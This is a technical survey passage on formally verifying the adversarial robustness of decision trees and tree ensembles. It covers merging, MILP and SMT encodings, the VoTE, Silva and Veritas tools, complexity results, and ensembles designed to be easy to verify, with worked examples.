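Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the true safe radius of an input to a single tree in three steps:

1. Start at the root with the whole input space and walk down the tree. Each split shortens one interval of the current box. The left child keeps the part at or below the threshold and the right child keeps the part above it.
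2. For each leaf, measure how far each feature of the input lies outside the box's interval. The gap is zero if the feature is already inside. Under ℓ∞, the distance to the box is the largest gap.
3. Take the smallest distance among the leaves with a different label.

Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.5) and the tree has four leaves:

| Leaf box | Label | Gaps in x₁ and x₂ | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance |
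|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.6, x₂ ≤ 0.75 | + | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.6, x₂ > 0.75 | − | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ > 0.6, x₂ ≤ 0.3 | − | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| x₁ > 0.6, x₂ > 0.3 | + | 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The input lies in the first box, so its label is +. Under ℓ∞, the nearest box labeled − is the third, and the safe radius is 0.2. Under ℓ1, the nearest is the second, and the radius is 0.25. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the algorithm works for every ℓp distance because the nearest point of a box is the same for all of them.

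With n nodes and d features, the time grows as nd. Chen and colleagues also give a version for ℓ∞ that takes time proportional to n, by carrying only the largest gap so far down each path. (Their printed pseudocode starts the smallest distance at 0 instead of infinity, which would make every answer 0.)

A tree with 1,000 leaves divides the input space into exactly 1,000 pieces, so the verifier can check them all without a gradient. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but k unstable neurons can divide the perturbation set into as many as 2^k pieces.

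A model that is easy for people to read can still be hard to verify. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* studies the similar problem of finding features whose change would flip a prediction. The 2025 version gives polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees, but shows that the problem is intractable for decision lists and decision sets, which are models built from if-then rules.

### Adding up each tree's worst leaf

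For two classes, an ensemble's margin is the sum of one leaf value from each tree, with signs chosen so that a positive sum means the ensemble predicts the correct class. With more classes, the margin over one rival class is the sum for the trees that score the correct class minus the sum for the trees that score the rival.

In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) bound this sum one tree at a time. For each tree, they find the lowest value among the leaves that the perturbation set can reach, and then add up these values. Computing this tree-wise bound takes one pass over the leaves.

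Take a single feature with x = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, so that the perturbation set is the interval [0.3, 0.7], and an ensemble of two trees:

- Tree A outputs −1 above 0.6 and +2 otherwise.
- Tree B outputs −1 at or below 0.4 and +2 otherwise.

Each tree can reach a leaf with the value −1, so the tree-wise bound is −2, which does not certify the prediction. But reaching both leaves at once would require a number that is both above 0.6 and at or below 0.4, which is impossible. At least one tree therefore always outputs +2, so the true minimum is +1 and the prediction is safe.

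*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) also explains that results on single trees do not combine because an attack on one tree may be incompatible with an attack on another. The error also adds up. An ensemble of 50 such pairs, each with its own feature, has a true minimum of +50 but a tree-wise bound of −100.

### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues recover the missing information with a graph. Its nodes are the leaves that the perturbation set can reach, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. In the example there are four leaves and three edges:

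- A at or below 0.6, B at or below 0.4: 2 − 1 = 1
- A at or below 0.6, B above 0.4: 2 + 2 = 4
- A above 0.6, B above 0.4: −1 + 2 = 1

No edge joins the two leaves with the value −1, so the lowest possible sum is 1, the true minimum.

With K trees, every input selects one leaf from each tree. The boxes of these K leaves all contain the input, so every pair overlaps and the leaves form a clique (a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge). The graph gives exact answers only if the converse also holds, so that boxes that overlap in pairs always have a point in common. Many shapes lack this property. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three.

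If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region. In one dimension, take several intervals that overlap in pairs and let L be the largest of their left ends. Every interval starts at or before L and ends after L, since otherwise it would miss the interval that starts at L. Points just above L therefore lie in all of them. For instance, (0, 3], (1, 4] and (2, 5] share (2, 3]. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every feature, so applying this argument to each feature gives a shared box. Under ℓ∞ the perturbation set is also a box, so if it overlaps each of the others, the shared region contains an allowed input.

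Exact verification therefore means finding the clique of K leaves with the lowest sum. This would be hopeless for an arbitrary large graph, but overlapping boxes produce a restricted kind of graph. The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which one can draw its nodes as boxes that overlap exactly where the graph has edges. Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan, in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*, note that a graph with n nodes and boxicity k has only O((2n)^k) maximal cliques, meaning cliques that no further node can join. The boxicity of the leaf graph is at most the number of features, d. From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that K trees with at most n leaves each take no more than

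min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

time to verify exactly, which is polynomial in the size of the ensemble if d is fixed.

An ensemble is easier to verify when it uses few features. Suppose 100 trees with 64 leaves each use only two features. Their 6,300 splits cut the plane into at most 3,151 × 3,151 cells, or about 9.9 million. The ensemble's output is constant on each cell, so a computer can check every one, even though there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as features, the same bound on the number of cells is too large to be useful.

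### Merging trees in groups

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues tighten the tree-wise bound in stages. They divide the trees into small groups (two to four trees in their experiments) and list every clique with one leaf from each tree in the group. The overlap of several boxes is also a box, so each clique can act as a leaf of a larger virtual tree. The new leaf's box is the shared region, and its value is the sum of the original leaf values.

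The tree-wise bound for the virtual trees is at least as tight as before, because it excludes impossible combinations within a group. Merging the virtual trees in the same way until only one is left makes the bound exact, and stopping earlier still gives a valid bound.

Suppose the example also has a tree C, which outputs −2 for inputs above 0.4 and up to 0.6, and +1 elsewhere. Bounding the three trees separately gives −1 − 1 − 2 = −4. Merging A and B raises the bound to 1 − 2 = −1. Merging all three raises it to +2, which is the margin at every point of the perturbation set.

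A second method improves the bound without a full merge. It places the trees in a row and finds the path with the lowest sum, where each step goes from a leaf of one tree to an overlapping leaf of the next. Dynamic programming avoids listing every path by storing the lowest sum that ends at each leaf. For the trees A, B and C, the lowest path takes A's leaf above 0.6, B's leaf above 0.4 and C's middle leaf, for a total of −1 + 2 − 2 = −1. This bound is much better than −4, but no input can follow the path, because A's leaf and C's leaf don't overlap and the method only checks for overlap between neighbouring trees.

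### Tightness and speed

Chen and colleagues tested gradient boosted ensembles of 4 to 1,000 trees on nine datasets. They scaled the features to between 0 and 1 and found each certified ℓ∞ radius by a ten-step binary search. They computed the true safe radius with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises linear functions with some whole-number variables. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) supplied the encoding. The table gives averages per input for seven of the ensembles, all with ordinary training and without the path method.

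| Data | Trees | True radius | Certified radius | MILP time | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| Forest cover | 80 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
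| MNIST, twos against sixes | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s |

Over all nine datasets, the certified radius was between 66% and 100% of the true one. The percentages for forest cover, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS are approximate, because MILP was so slow on these datasets that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, while the merging method's averages cover 500.

The path method gave slightly tighter bounds, but its effect on running time varied. On HIGGS, it raised the certified radius from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds. On an MNIST model trained for robustness, it raised the radius from 0.253 to 0.264, the same as the MILP average, and cut the time from 12.6 to 7.7 seconds because it needed fewer levels of merging.

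The usual MILP relaxation lets the integer variables take fractional values. On the models with ordinary training, it certified only an eighth to a third of the true radius and was at best about twice as fast as the exact solver.

Attacks also made some models look far more robust than they were. On web spam, a gradient-free attack needed an average change of 0.027 to flip the prediction, but the true safe radius averaged 0.00076, about 36 times smaller.

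The perturbation set can be any box, so the same method can answer other questions about a model. If the box lets one feature take any value and fixes the others, a certificate proves that this feature alone cannot change the prediction. Chen and colleagues used such boxes to map the pixels of an MNIST image that cannot change the prediction on their own.

The computation needed for merging grows quickly, though. If each tree has 30 reachable leaves, a pair of trees can have 900 virtual leaves, a group of four 810,000, and a group of eight about 656 billion. Many robustness problems stay manageable because a small perturbation set reaches few leaves. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) tested merging on harder problems in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, bounding the highest output of 25 to 500 trees over random regions of the input space. With a limit of 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory,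 merging brought the gap between the upper and lower bounds to at most half the upper bound in only 3% to 11% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Devos and colleagues give two reasons for the loose bounds. First, the method has only a few levels, each much harder than the last, so it often stalls early. Second, most of the work within a level goes into combinations that do not affect the bound. The method also produces a concrete counterexample only if it finishes the last merge.

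### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ensemble's output can be positive is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT formulas into trees. A 3-SAT formula consists of m clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to find values for the variables that make every clause true.

Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its variables one after another. The tree outputs −m if the clause is false and +1 if it is true. For the clause above, the output is −m only when a is false, b is true and c is false.

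If every clause is true, the trees' outputs sum to m. If any clause is false, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. A positive sum is therefore possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

This becomes a robustness problem if every feature starts at 0.5, which makes all the variables false, and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5 are allowed. If the starting values solve the formula, we already know it is solvable. Otherwise the sum starts negative, and an allowed change can make it positive exactly when a solution exists. The tree-wise bound is useless here because each clause can be true on its own, so the bound is the same for every formula with m clauses, solvable or not.

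Verifying an ensemble is hard even when its trees are small, since each tree in this proof has only three splits. The 2024 version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* likewise proves that a related problem about majority votes is NP-hard even when each ensemble member has at most a fixed size.

Ensembles trained in the ordinary way may still be easier to verify than the worst case. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted ensembles, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the type of ensemble may not explain the whole gap.

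### Stumps under different norms

A stump is a tree with a single split, like trees A and B. Andriushchenko and Hein showed that ensembles of stumps are easy to verify exactly under ℓ∞. They group the stumps by feature and add up each group, which gives a step function of one variable. For each feature, they take the lowest step within ε of the input. Each feature moves independently under ℓ∞, so all the features can take their worst values at once, and adding the lowest steps gives the true minimum. A and B split the same feature, and their sum has the steps 1, 4 and 1, so grouping gives the correct answer of 1. The time grows as T log T for T stumps because the method has to sort the thresholds.

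The ℓ0 distance counts how many features change, however much each one changes. Wang and colleagues compute the largest drop in the margin that each feature can cause, then subtract the k largest drops from the margin if k features may change. This is also exact and takes little more than linear time.

Under ℓ1 the features share a budget, which makes the problem much harder. Suppose ε is 1 and the margin is 7. Moving the first feature past its threshold uses 0.6 of the budget and lowers the margin by 5. Moving the second or third past its threshold uses 0.49 and lowers the margin by 4. The first feature lowers the margin most per unit of budget, but moving it leaves too little to move either of the others. Moving the second and third instead uses 0.98 and lowers the margin to −1.

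Choosing which thresholds to cross is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that verifying stumps is NP-complete for every ℓp distance with p between 0 and infinity, exclusive. They give each item its own feature and stump. For an item of weight w, the threshold lies w^(1/p) from the input, and crossing it lowers the margin by the item's value. The ℓp distance adds up the p-th powers of the changes, so crossing a set of thresholds uses the total weight of the corresponding items. If the margin starts at the knapsack problem's target value, it can reach zero or less exactly when some set of items within the weight limit is worth at least that target.

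The table shows how the difficulty depends on the model and the distance:

| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 | ℓp, 0 < p < ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Ensemble of stumps | T log T | Nearly linear | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) studies ensembles whose trees cannot interfere with one another, for instance because no two trees share a feature. Under ℓ∞, the worst leaves of such trees are always compatible, so the tree-wise bound is exact and verification takes linear time. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the problem stays NP-hard because the perturbations needed to reach those leaves share one budget.

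Calzavara and colleagues also claim NP-hardness for ℓ0, but that part of the proof does not work. It represents a whole number s by a tree with s splits, so a 20-digit number would need at least 10^19 splits, and the reduction does not run in polynomial time. Their own algorithm for ℓ0 takes time roughly proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features that may change. The number of features that may change never needs to exceed the number in the model, so the algorithm is polynomial.

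### Bounds for a shared budget

For stumps under ℓ1, Wang and colleagues adapt a standard knapsack algorithm. They divide the budget into small steps and, one feature at a time, build a table of the lowest margin reachable with each number of steps. For other values of p, the table can track p-th powers of the changes instead.

The method rounds in the attacker's favour so that rounding never hides a real attack. It rounds down the amount of budget each change uses, by up to one step, and rounds the total budget up. Suppose ε is 1 and crossing two thresholds uses 0.555 and 0.475, which together slightly exceed the budget. With steps of 0.1, these amounts count as 0.5 and 0.4, so the table wrongly allows both crossings and the bound is too low. With steps of 0.01, they count as 0.55 and 0.47. Their sum of 1.02 exceeds the rounded budget of 1.01, so the table correctly excludes the pair.

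On five two-class problems with 20 stumps each, the verified error rate was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact rate from MILP. The method was 40 to 120 times faster, but MILP needed only about a tenth of a second per input. The speed matters more for training, which has to compute such bounds many times.

The exact ℓ0 results showed a weakness in the same models, which had been trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. If one feature could take any value, the error rate was 4.5% for distinguishing ones from fives in MNIST, 26.4% for distinguishing twos from sixes, and 100% for diabetes. The diabetes data has only eight features, so an arbitrary change to one is a large perturbation.

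Deeper trees need an extra check under ℓ1 and ℓ2, because the perturbation set is no longer a box. Suppose three leaves of different trees each require a different feature to rise by 0.4, and the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation can be at most 1. An allowed input can reach any two of the leaves with a total change of 0.8, but reaching all three would take 1.2. Pairwise checks would miss this. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the shared box of each clique and measure its distance from the input, as in the algorithm for a single tree. On five ensembles of 20 trees under ℓ1, two levels of merging in groups of three gave the exact error rate in four cases and 8.8% instead of 8.6% in the fifth. The method ran about two to eight times as fast as MILP.

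## Solvers and search for tree ensembles

Chen and colleagues' merging method gives an ensemble's exact minimum only if it finishes its last level, which often takes too much time and memory. The alternatives are to write the problem as constraints for a general solver or to search through boxes of inputs directly.

Trees A and C from the merging example, which split a single feature x, are enough to show how the encodings work:

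- Tree A outputs +2 at or below 0.6 and −1 above.
- Tree C outputs −2 above 0.4 and up to 0.6, and +1 elsewhere.

At x₀ = 0.3 the margin is 2 + 1 = 3. It drops to 0 as soon as x exceeds 0.4, so the true safe radius is 0.1.

### Trees as a mixed-integer programme

Kantchelian and colleagues search for the nearest counterexample with MILP. Each distinct split gets a variable that is 1 if the input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. In the example, p stands for x ≤ 0.4 and q for x ≤ 0.6. Both trees test x ≤ 0.6, so they share q, which stops the solver from combining incompatible leaves. With a₁ and a₂ for the leaves of A from left to right, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for those of C, the constraints are:

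- p ≤ q, because a number at or below 0.4 is also at or below 0.6.
- a₁ + a₂ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1, so that each tree uses exactly one leaf.
- a₁ = q and c₁ = p, for the first split of each tree.
- c₂ ≤ q ≤ 1 − c₃, for the second split of C. These are inequalities because an input that goes left at the first split never gets this far.
- 2a₁ − a₂ + c₁ − 2c₂ + c₃ ≤ 0, so that the margin is zero or less.

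The solver minimises 0.3 − 0.1p − 0.2q, which is the distance from x₀ to the chosen interval. If p and q are both 1, the distance is 0 but the margin is 3, which breaks the last constraint. If only q is 1, the constraints set a₁ and c₂ to 1, and the margin is 0 at a distance of 0.1. If both are 0, the margin is also 0, but the distance is 0.3. The minimum is therefore 0.1, the true safe radius.

Only the split variables must be integers, because once they are fixed, the constraints force every leaf variable to 0 or 1. This leaves the solver fewer variables to branch on. With several features, the objective for ℓ0, ℓ1 or squared ℓ2 sums one distance expression per feature. For ℓ∞, the objective is a single extra variable constrained to be at least as large as each feature's distance. Further constraints can exclude impossible inputs, for example by requiring that exactly one of several binary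 features equals 1.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the encoding with the solver Gurobi on MNIST twos and sixes. For 100 images, they found the nearest counterexample under all four distances, both for 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and for a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. They also trained 1,000 trees of depth 6 on more than 11 million adversarial examples. On that ensemble, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

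### Trees as a logical formula

An SMT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. VeriGB, the tool that Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) present in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, writes the model and the existence of a counterexample as one formula. For trees A and C with ε = 0.2, all four of these conditions must hold:

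- (x ≤ 0.6 and w_A = 2) or (x > 0.6 and w_A = −1)
- (x ≤ 0.4 and w_C = 1) or (0.4 < x ≤ 0.6 and w_C = −2) or (x > 0.6 and w_C = 1)
- w_A + w_C ≤ 0
- 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5

Each pair of brackets describes one leaf. The solver could return the counterexample x = 0.45, with w_A = 2 and w_C = −2. With ε = 0.05 the formula has no solution, which proves that the prediction is safe.

Before calling the solver, VeriGB removes every leaf that the perturbation set cannot reach. In the example, this removes both leaves above 0.6 and fixes w_A at 2. Under ℓ∞, this step only requires comparing the thresholds on each path with each feature's allowed interval. VeriGB then checks the rival classes in parallel and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

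Einziger and colleagues allowed 10 minutes per input. The table shows results for 200 MNIST training images in which every pixel could change by one brightness level out of 255.

| Depth | Trees | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 50 | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 15% | 25% | 60% |

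Timeouts were far less common on other datasets. On traffic signs with 43 classes, only 1% of checks timed out even for large models. For models that predict house prices, there were no timeouts below 500 trees and 16% at 500. In that test, only the six features that measure floor or land area could change, which probably explains why such large ensembles were manageable.

When the solver runs out of time, the method in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) splits the input space at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, prunes the trees for each half and runs the solver again. The halves can run on separate machines, and an answer for one half remains valid even if the other never finishes.

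*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies SMT to an XGBoost model of ground movement in earthquakes. It encodes each tree as nested if-then-else expressions instead of a list of paths. The model has 100 trees of depth 5, with 2,380 leaves in total. The encoding rounds thresholds and leaf values to single precision to match XGBoost.

### Enumerating and refining boxes

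VoTE, described by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, needs no general solver. It picks a leaf from the first tree, then one from the second, and so on, while tracking the box of inputs that reach every leaf picked so far. If the box becomes empty, it backtracks. Once it has a leaf from every tree, the ensemble's output is constant on the box, and VoTE checks that output. At each split it tries the smaller part of the box first, because that part is likely to become empty sooner. On handwritten digits, this made it 5.4 to 12.1 times as fast as always trying the left branch first.

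One test used 3,000 inputs and models that predict from six features whether two vehicles will collide. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05, VoTE took 2 seconds in total for 25 boosted trees of depth 5 and 42 minutes for a random forest of 25 trees of depth 20. On MNIST, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let pixels change by one brightness level only within a 5 × 5 window, and repeated the check for each window position. VoTE checked the whole test set this way in about 8 minutes for 100 boosted trees of depth 10. When they used it to list every box in the full input space, it had not finished after 72 hours with just five trees of that depth.

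VoTE also has a quick check on the range of a model's outputs, which adds up the trees' lowest values and, separately, their highest. The soundness proof assumes that higher scores never give lower outputs in any later processing step. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani say this holds for the softmax, but raising one score lowers the other probabilities. If two scores each lie between 0 and 1, applying the softmax to the two lowest scores and then to the two highest gives 0.5 both times, but scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which are outside that range. VoTE's robustness check does not rely on this bound.

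Silva, the tool from Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, avoids listing every combination by bounding each box before it splits it. Abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis that replaces sets of possible values with simpler sets that enclose them. Silva uses boxes, which describe the regions of ordinary decision trees exactly. For each box, it adds up the lowest and highest score that each tree could give each class:

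1. If the original class is certain to win, Silva sets the box aside.
2. If the original class is certain not to be the sole winner, the box contains only counterexamples, and Silva returns it.
3. Otherwise, it splits the box along the leaves of the next tree.

After the last tree, each remaining box reaches only one leaf per tree, so the bounds are exact and the method is complete.

Ranzato and Zanella compared Silva on MNIST with a later version of VoTE, which they say also refines boxes step by step. Every pixel could change by one brightness level, and the time limit was seven hours for the whole test set. The times are in seconds.

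| Model | Trees, depth | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25, 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Random forest | 50, 10 | 4,353 | 7,704 |
| Random forest | 75, 5 | 8,289 | timed out |
| Boosted | 75, 10 | 6 | 116 |
| Boosted | 100, 10 | 147 | 974 |
| Boosted | 150, 10 | 9,459 | timed out |

Silva was faster on all but the smallest of these models. In the two rows where VoTE timed out, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image and left about 0.8% of the images undecided. The two tools ran on separately trained models with the same settings, and the shares of robust images differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, a gap Ranzato and Zanella could not explain.

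These times cannot be compared with VeriGB's, even though both papers test MNIST at the same perturbation size. On models with 50 boosted trees of depth 10, VeriGB proved 53% of images robust and found counterexamples for 38.5%, while Silva found 94% robust. Both methods are complete, so the models must differ. VeriGB's models came from the scikit-learn library and Silva's from CatBoost. VeriGB also seems to count trees per class, whereas a single CatBoost tree can hold scores for all ten digits.

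### Searching the most dangerous combination first

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Devos and colleagues, proposes Veritas, which also adds one tree at a time but always extends the combination that could still lead to the lowest margin. It estimates this margin by summing the values of the leaves chosen so far and, for each remaining tree, the lowest value of any leaf that overlaps the current box. The leaves from the remaining trees need not overlap each other, so the estimate is never above the true minimum for that box.

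Take all three trees from the merging example, where B outputs −1 at or below 0.4 and +2 above, and x ranges over [0.3, 0.7]. The search goes as follows:

1. Before any choice, the lowest leaves of A, B and C give −1 − 1 − 2 = −4.
2. Veritas tries both leaves of A. Above 0.6, B can only output 2 and C only 1, so the estimate is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. At or below 0.6, B can still output −1 and C −2, so the estimate is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The lower bound on the margin is now −1.
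3. Veritas continues with the second case and tries both leaves of B. At or below 0.4, the estimate is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Above 0.4, it is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

Every open case now has an estimate of 2, so the margin is at least 2 everywhere and the prediction is safe. Silva would reach the same boxes here. On a larger ensemble, Silva splits all undecided boxes by one tree before moving to the next, while Veritas can follow one suspicious combination to the end without exploring the rest.

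The lowest estimate among the open cases is a valid lower bound at every step, even if the search runs out of time. To get an upper bound as well, Veritas multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor between 0 and 1, which favours nearly complete combinations. Each complete combination corresponds to real inputs, so its margin is an upper bound on the minimum. The factor then rises towards 1 as the search continues.

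Devos and colleagues describe the search as a maximisation and state that with a factor of 0.5 it finds at least half the true maximum. This holds only if the partial sums are never negative, and in boosted trees they can be. Suppose one tree outputs −10 for x ≤ 0 and 0.5 otherwise, and a second outputs 12 for x ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The highest sum is −10 + 12 = 2. With a factor of 0.5, x ≤ 0 scores −10 + 0.5 × 12 = −4 and x > 0 scores 0.5, so the search returns 0.5, which is still a valid bound but only a quarter of the maximum.

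Veritas and the merging method were tested on the same models. For an MNIST ensemble with 50 trees of depth 5, the test consisted of 1,260 binary searches for the safe radius against a chosen rival digit. Each search had ten steps, with a limit of 10 seconds per step. Veritas gave a tighter bound on the margin every time, but this led to a larger certified radius in only 15.5% of searches. It proved that its radius was exact in 99% of searches. In 59% of the bound calculations, it matched the merging method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster.

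They also ran Veritas on the harder problems where merging mostly gave loose bounds, with trees of depth 3 to 8. Within the same 30 seconds, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging. The gap between its bounds was at most half the upper bound in over 95% of cases on three of the four datasets, and in 69% of cases on HIGGS.

Devos and colleagues left VoTE and Silva out of their comparison because those tools check a single perturbation size instead of estimating a distance. Running the check repeatedly in a binary search would give a distance, so a direct comparison was possible, at least on small ensembles.

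### More than two classes

Comparing the correct class with each rival separately is enough to prove that a prediction is safe, but it may not show whether an attacker can produce one particular class. Suppose a changed input gives the correct class a score of 2, the attacker's target 3 and a third class 5. The target beats the correct class in the pairwise check, but the model predicts the third class.

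*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that a naive reduction to two-class problems can give incorrect results. It proposes a heuristic that handles several classes together and gives approximate answers.

### What makes a trained ensemble quick to verify

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* used the MILP encoding with the open-source solver SCIP and found that verification time grows exponentially with model size. For random forests of up to 125 trees, using a tenth as many trees sped up the search for a suitable perturbation size by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

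The training method also seems to affect verification time. On each dataset, the slowest of eight types of model took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. Groot and Robust RF, two methods for building robust random forests, trained their forests quickly, but verifying the forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. Ordinary boosted trees were among the least robust models, so they may have been quick to verify partly because their counterexamples were easy to find.

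Adding random noise to the training data can make verification much slower. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's collision tests, it raised the time for 25 trees of depth 20 from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. They found that many branches in forests trained without noise ended before the maximum depth, which left fewer combinations to check.

Einziger and colleagues conclude that shallow trees are both more robust and easier to verify, but their comparison of MNIST models with about 96% accuracy supports only the first claim. For a model with 100 trees of depth 4, VeriGB proved 53% of images robust and timed out on 3%. For a model with 18 trees of depth 20, it proved only 27.5% robust but never timed out. Shallow models need more trees to be accurate. Proving an input robust also requires ruling out every combination across the trees, whereas the search can stop at the first counterexample.

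Boosted trees can take longer to verify than random forests. On Sensorless, a dataset of electric motor measurements with 48 features, Silva took 3.6 minutes to check 10,000 inputs for a random forest with 30 trees of depth 10, but almost seven hours for 30 boosted trees of depth 7. Ranzato and Zanella suggest this is because CatBoost, which trained the boosted trees, uses the same split across a whole level of a tree, so a perturbation can reach more leaves.

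### Why exact verification often works

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but a small perturbation set usually leaves a much smaller problem. Only thresholds inside the set matter, and a tree with one reachable leaf contributes a constant. If the set contains only ten thresholds, each on a different feature, it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions with different outputs, however many trees the ensemble has. With 40 such thresholds, there can be about a trillion regions. More trees, deeper trees and larger perturbations tend to bring more thresholds into the set.

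If no two trees share a feature, the tree-wise bound is exact under ℓ∞, and so is the first estimate in Veritas. Such an ensemble is the worst case for VoTE, which lists combinations and can't discard any of them in this case. If all the trees use the same one or two features, there are few regions to check. The hard ensembles are between these two extremes, with enough sharing to make the bounds loose and too many features to list the regions. This may partly explain why MILP was so much slower for 300 trees on HIGGS, which has only a few dozen features, than for 1,000 trees on MNIST twos and sixes.

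Difficulty also varies greatly between inputs to the same model. For the 30 boosted trees on Sensorless, Silva settled 99.05% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each, but 0.26% took more than five minutes, and the slowest took nearly 14 minutes.

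## Tree ensembles built to be easy to verify

If no two trees share a feature, adding up each tree's worst leaf gives the exact minimum margin under ℓ∞. Few useful ensembles meet this condition, because the most informative features tend to appear in many trees. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* relaxes the condition by letting trees share a feature if their split points on it are far apart.

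### Keeping thresholds apart

Let ε be the size of the allowed perturbation. An ensemble is large-spread if, for every feature, each threshold in one tree differs from each threshold in any other tree by more than 2ε. A feature with value x can move anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. This range has width 2ε, so it never contains thresholds from two trees, and each feature can change the path through at most one tree. Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close, because a single tree is easy to verify.

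For example, suppose tree A outputs −1 above 0.6 and +2 otherwise, and tree B outputs −1 at or below 0.4 and +2 otherwise. For ε = 0.2, the thresholds would have to be more than 0.4 apart, but they are only 0.2 apart. A perturbation can move an input at 0.5 across either threshold but not both, so the tree-wise bound is too low.

If A's threshold is 0.85 instead, the gap is 0.45 and the condition holds. An input at 0.5 can cross only B's threshold, and an input at 0.7 can cross only A's. The tree-wise bound is 2 − 1 = 1 in both cases, which is exact. The original pair is also large-spread if ε is below 0.1.

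Under ℓ0 a changed feature can take any value, so no gap is wide enough and the trees must not share features at all.

### Votes and scores

In an ensemble that classifies by majority vote, an attacker must make more than half the trees vote for the wrong class. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest input change that produces a wrong vote. Attacks on different trees of a large-spread ensemble change different features, so the attacker can combine them freely. The smallest successful attack therefore targets the trees that need the smallest changes.

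For example, suppose five trees need changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, each to a single feature, and the attacker needs to change three trees. The smallest three changes have a combined size of 0.2 under ℓ∞ (their maximum), 0.5 under ℓ1 (their sum) and 0.3 under ℓ2 (the square root of the sum of their squares). With K trees and N nodes in total, the calculation takes time N + K log K for any of these norms.

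In a boosted ensemble the trees contribute scores instead of equal votes, so a small perturbation that attacks one tree may barely lower the margin. This doesn't matter under ℓ∞, where the tree-wise bound is exact and verification takes linear time, but under ℓ1 and ℓ2 the problem remains NP-hard.

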